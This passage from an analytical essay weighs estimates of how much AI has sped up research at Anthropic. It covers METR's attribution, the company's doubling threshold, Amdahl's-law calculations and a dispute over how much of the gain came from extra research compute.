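METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. Outsiders therefore have to take the 80% estimate largely on trust. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted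 report.

### Estimates before November

Estimates from early 2026 were much lower. *My picture of the present in AI* estimated a research engineering speedup of about 1.4x at OpenAI and Anthropic at the start of the year and 1.6x by spring. After the Mythos Preview announcement, Redwood Research guessed an uplift of 1.55, which by Redwood's formula would make overall AI progress only 1.18 times as fast.

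Anthropic's staff gave a much higher figure in the survey behind the April system card. The geometric mean of their answers, which limits the effect of a few huge ones, was about 4x compared with having no AI. Anthropic estimated that this still made overall progress less than twice as fast.

AECI had already bent upwards by then. The April ratio was between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on the breakpoint, so even the lowest value was close to METR's later 1.9. Yet Anthropic concluded that AI was not the cause. It interviewed the people behind the gains it could identify and found that they hadn't had significant help from AI. It also followed up several early reports that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution, and found that the contributions were smaller than reported. We therefore can't tell from the ratio alone why progress sped up. The case for AI as the cause in November depends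 on evidence that Anthropic redacted.

Surveys of this kind are weak evidence too. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic used a staff survey to argue that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not automate research. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the survey provided little support for it, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative.

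By August, Anthropic's own estimate of the speedup was close to 2. In its public risk report, the company wrote that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

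The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates. It attracted attention because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as its threshold. According to Cotra, meeting the threshold requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, and that automation be a plausible cause.

Late in September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speedup of at least 1.5x, Mowshowitz reports, and the one for a Haiku model estimated about 1.7x. Adding unreleased models to the data raised the Haiku estimate to about 1.9x. Without them, the data also fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no lasting change of pace. Early in November, Anthropic wrote in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, basing this on its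 overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed from current ones.

### How much uplift a doubling takes

Doubling the pace of overall progress requires staff to work much more than twice as fast, because staff are only one input. Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If staff and experiment compute have equal weights, staff would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at the old rate, so the staff speedup must keep rising to hold the new pace. Cotra's rough guess is that staff would currently need to work 10 times as fast.

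Other estimates vary widely. The last column shows the smallest share of staff work a lab would have to fully automate to reach each uplift if people did everything else at the old speed.

| Estimate | Researcher uplift needed for a doubling | Smallest share automated |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | 71% |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 | 81% |
| AI Futures Project, as Redwood Research understands its model | 8 | 88% |
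| Cotra, after months of faster progress | 10 | 90% |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | about 40 | 98% |

Kwa's figure is the lowest, probably because it refers to research progress. Greenblatt's formula gives almost exactly twice the research progress at 3.5, and a smaller gain in overall progress.

Anthropic's figure of 40 comes from its April statement that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood Research doubts this, and under its formula an uplift of 40 would speed up overall progress 5.4 times. For 40 to give only a doubling, the exponent on labour would have to be about 0.25, less than half of Greenblatt's 0.55. Cotra reports that Anthropic's staff now informally put their uplift at about 12x. If that is roughly right and AI caused most of the near-doubling, 40 was too high, which would also count against such a low exponent. But people tend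 to overestimate how much AI helps them. An uplift of 12 would mean finishing 100 weeks of work in little more than eight, less time than the earlier example allowed for meetings alone.

### Did chips do part of the work?

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that METR credits AI with gains that came from additional chips. METR ruled out training compute as the source of those gains, but Tadepalli's argument concerns research compute, which is used to run experiments.

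Suppose AI makes researchers K times as productive, so they can think up and code K times as many experiments. Each additional chip is then worth more to the lab, and if chip prices stay the same, the lab should add chips until it has K times as many. By Greenblatt's formula, research then goes K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K times as fast, with researchers accounting for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. Applying this split to METR's 80% gives 44% of the acceleration from AI and 36% from compute, leaving 20% unexplained. These figures come from Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post.

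METR's interviews provide some support for the bound. One researcher said that only ideas and compute were still bottlenecks, not code. Others described trying many more ideas at once, which takes compute.

Tadepalli's weakest assumption is that each additional chip costs the same as the last. A lab has to buy chips in a tight market or take them from training and paying customers, so the cost probably rises. If it rises steeply, the lab adds fewer chips and AI's share of the credit is larger. By Tadepalli's calculation, that share reaches 80% only if the cost of an additional chip rises about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. If staff and compute are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost quadruples.

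Anthropic may also have been slow to move chips. For AI to deserve 80%, the company must have made less than a third of the ideal adjustment after a year, which Tadepalli finds hard to believe of a leading lab. METR's figure would also hold if labour had an exponent of about 0.9. But labs spend less on staff than on research compute, which suggests a much lower exponent.

Part of the dispute is about what "due to AI" means. If Anthropic added chips because AI had made its researchers more productive, it would have had no reason to add them without AI, and METR can reasonably count the whole gain. But the narrower figure is the right one for Amdahl's law, because the law is about staff time.

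Anthropic could check this argument against the growth of its own research compute. If AI and compute together caused 80% of a 1.9x speedup, research compute must have grown to about 2.1 times what it would otherwise have been (K ≈ 2.1). Experiment compute in the AI field normally grows three- to fourfold a year, so Anthropic's would have had to grow about six- to eightfold. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year, according to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, and a company growing that fast can buy many more chips whether or not AI helps its researchers. Compute allocation is one of three measures Anthropic wants to publish regularly, and a few years of those figures would show whether its research compute outpaced the old trend.

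### Running the law backwards

Amdahl's law can also start from a speedup and give the share of work a lab must have automated. If the overall speedup is S, the formula rearranges to

f = (1 − 1/S) / (1 − 1/s)

If the automated work takes no time, f = 1 − 1/S, so a speedup of 1.9 requires f to be at least 47%. If the automated work goes only ten times faster, f must be 53%.

Like the cap, the calculation assumes fixed proportions of work and no speedup in the work that AI didn't automate. It also assumes that the lab's models improve in step with the speed of its staff. The table repeats the calculation for several readings of METR's result. The 80% column attributes 80% of the additional speed to AI, so 1.9 becomes 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72. Applying the percentages to the logarithm of the speedup instead would give 40% and 25% in the row for 1.9.

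| Measured speedup | AI causes all of it | AI causes 80% (METR) | AI causes 44% (Tadepalli) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1, lowest of METR's analyses | 9% | 7% | 4% |
| 1.3, bottom of the interval | 23% | 19% | 12% |
| 1.4, other labs included | 29% | 24% | 15% |
| 1.9, progress on AECI | 47% | 42% | 28% |
| 3, top of the interval | 67% | 62% | 47% |

The best estimate of performance engineering's share was 10% to 15%, and a share of 30% was unlikely. A few readings in the upper rows are consistent with a share of 15% or less. Even under Tadepalli's attribution, a speedup of 1.9 requires a share of 28%, which is about the highest that seemed possible for any lab.

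If the lab can change its mix of work, and the elasticity of substitution between performance engineering and other work is 0.5, the share of work that must be performance engineering for a 1.9x speedup falls from 47% to 27%. Adding Tadepalli's attribution lowers it to 15%, which would fit the bound. But reaching 15% requires infinitely fast performance engineering and treating overall progress as staff speed.

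Dropping the last assumption raises the requirement a lot. In Greenblatt's formula, overall progress is two-thirds research progress, so a 1.9x overall speedup requires research to go (3 × 1.9 − 1)/2 = 2.35 times as fast. If research compute gets no additional boost, staff have to work 2.35^(1/0.55) = 4.7 times as fast.

| Reading of the 1.9x speedup | Researcher uplift needed | Smallest f | Weeks left of 100 |
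|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes all of it, with no additional research compute | 4.7 | 79% | 21 |
| AI causes 80%, with no additional research compute | 3.8 | 74% | 26 |
| AI and research compute cause 80% together, growing in step | 2.1 | 52% | 48 |

On all three readings, the lab has to save at least half of its staff time, several times more than performance engineering ever took up. The index could overstate the acceleration, and the formula's constants are guesses, but modest errors couldn't explain a gap this large. Even at the bottom of METR's interval, with 80% of the speedup due to AI and no additional compute, f would have to be 43%.

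### Where the rest of the speedup came from

A lab can go well past the cap for automating performance engineering alone without contradicting Amdahl's law if AI also speeds up the rest of the work, as it does at Anthropic. If performance engineering took 15 weeks of a 100-week project and now takes no time, the other 85 weeks would have to shrink to 21 to match the speedup in the first row of the last table, which is four times faster. To match the last row, they would have to shrink only to 48, which is 1.8 times faster.

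The last row is the easiest to reconcile with what AI can do. In the earlier example, choosing questions, interpreting results, meetings and similar work took 35 of the 100 weeks, and tests show little evidence that AI can take this work over. It could still take 35 weeks if 48 were left, but it would have to get faster if only 21 or 26 were left. So for the first two rows, either AI helps with judgement more than the tests suggest, or staff sped up less than those rows require and something else, probably compute, made up the difference. The 35 weeks are an invented figure, but the true one would have to be below about 26 to remove the problem. The last row's uplift of 2.1 is also within the range of 1.5 to 2.5 that best fits the evidence on code output from mid-2026.

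Performance engineering could have caused only a small part of the acceleration. If it took up 15% of staff time, AI now does it instantly, and faster code gives the lab 1.25 times as much effective compute, then research goes 1.21 times as fast and overall progress 1.14 times as fast. METR estimates a 1.9x speedup, so performance engineering would account for 0.14 of the additional 0.9, or about a sixth. To produce all of it, the lab's code would have to run 5.5 times as fast, which is more than twice the limit for a lab that starts at 40% utilisation.

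In April Anthropic thought it unlikely that any narrow capability could double its progress, because it was already devoting so much talent and compute to improving its models. It expected a doubling to require AI that could replace many senior researchers, or that had extreme specialised skills in core areas. Writing kernels could plausibly be such a skill, but a sixth of the acceleration is far short of a doubling.

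METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) is a pilot study that tests performance engineering directly. METR randomly assigned people to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours to speed up a script that fine-tunes (further trains) an existing model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

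That is a large improvement in one kind of work, but it hardly changes the pace of a whole lab. Suppose staff with Opus 4.6 already did performance engineering 3.8 times as fast as without AI, so that 15 weeks of it took about four. A further 1.8x speedup would cut those four weeks to a little over two and the lab's total from 88.9 weeks to 87.2, making the lab 2% faster. The study has no group without AI, so it can't show how much either model speeds people up compared with working without AI.

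### What the data can't separate

Nobody outside Anthropic can divide its acceleration between faster kernels, other coding and additional chips, and the published measures combine them. A kernel that Claude rewrites adds to the code count and, if Claude led the job, to the share of work that AI leads. The faster kernel also lets the same chips run more experiments. If Tadepalli's "research compute" means chip-hours, a 25% efficiency gain doesn't change it, and the effect is counted in AI's share or the unexplained remainder. If it means effective compute, the gain is counted as compute even though AI did the work.

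AECI doesn't help separate the effects of kernels, coding tools and chip supply, because it gives one score per model. All three probably improved over the same months, and too few models have set a new high since October 2025 to estimate each effect.

A lab could use its own data to separate the effects of efficiency, hardware and staff uplift. It could rerun a fixed set of experiments every quarter on the same chips with its current code, and the fall in running time would measure the gain in efficiency. The growth in chip-hours spent on experiments would measure the growth in hardware. Greenblatt's formula would then give the staff uplift as the remainder, which would also include any error in the formula's exponents. Splitting that uplift between performance engineering and other coding would still require an estimate of f.
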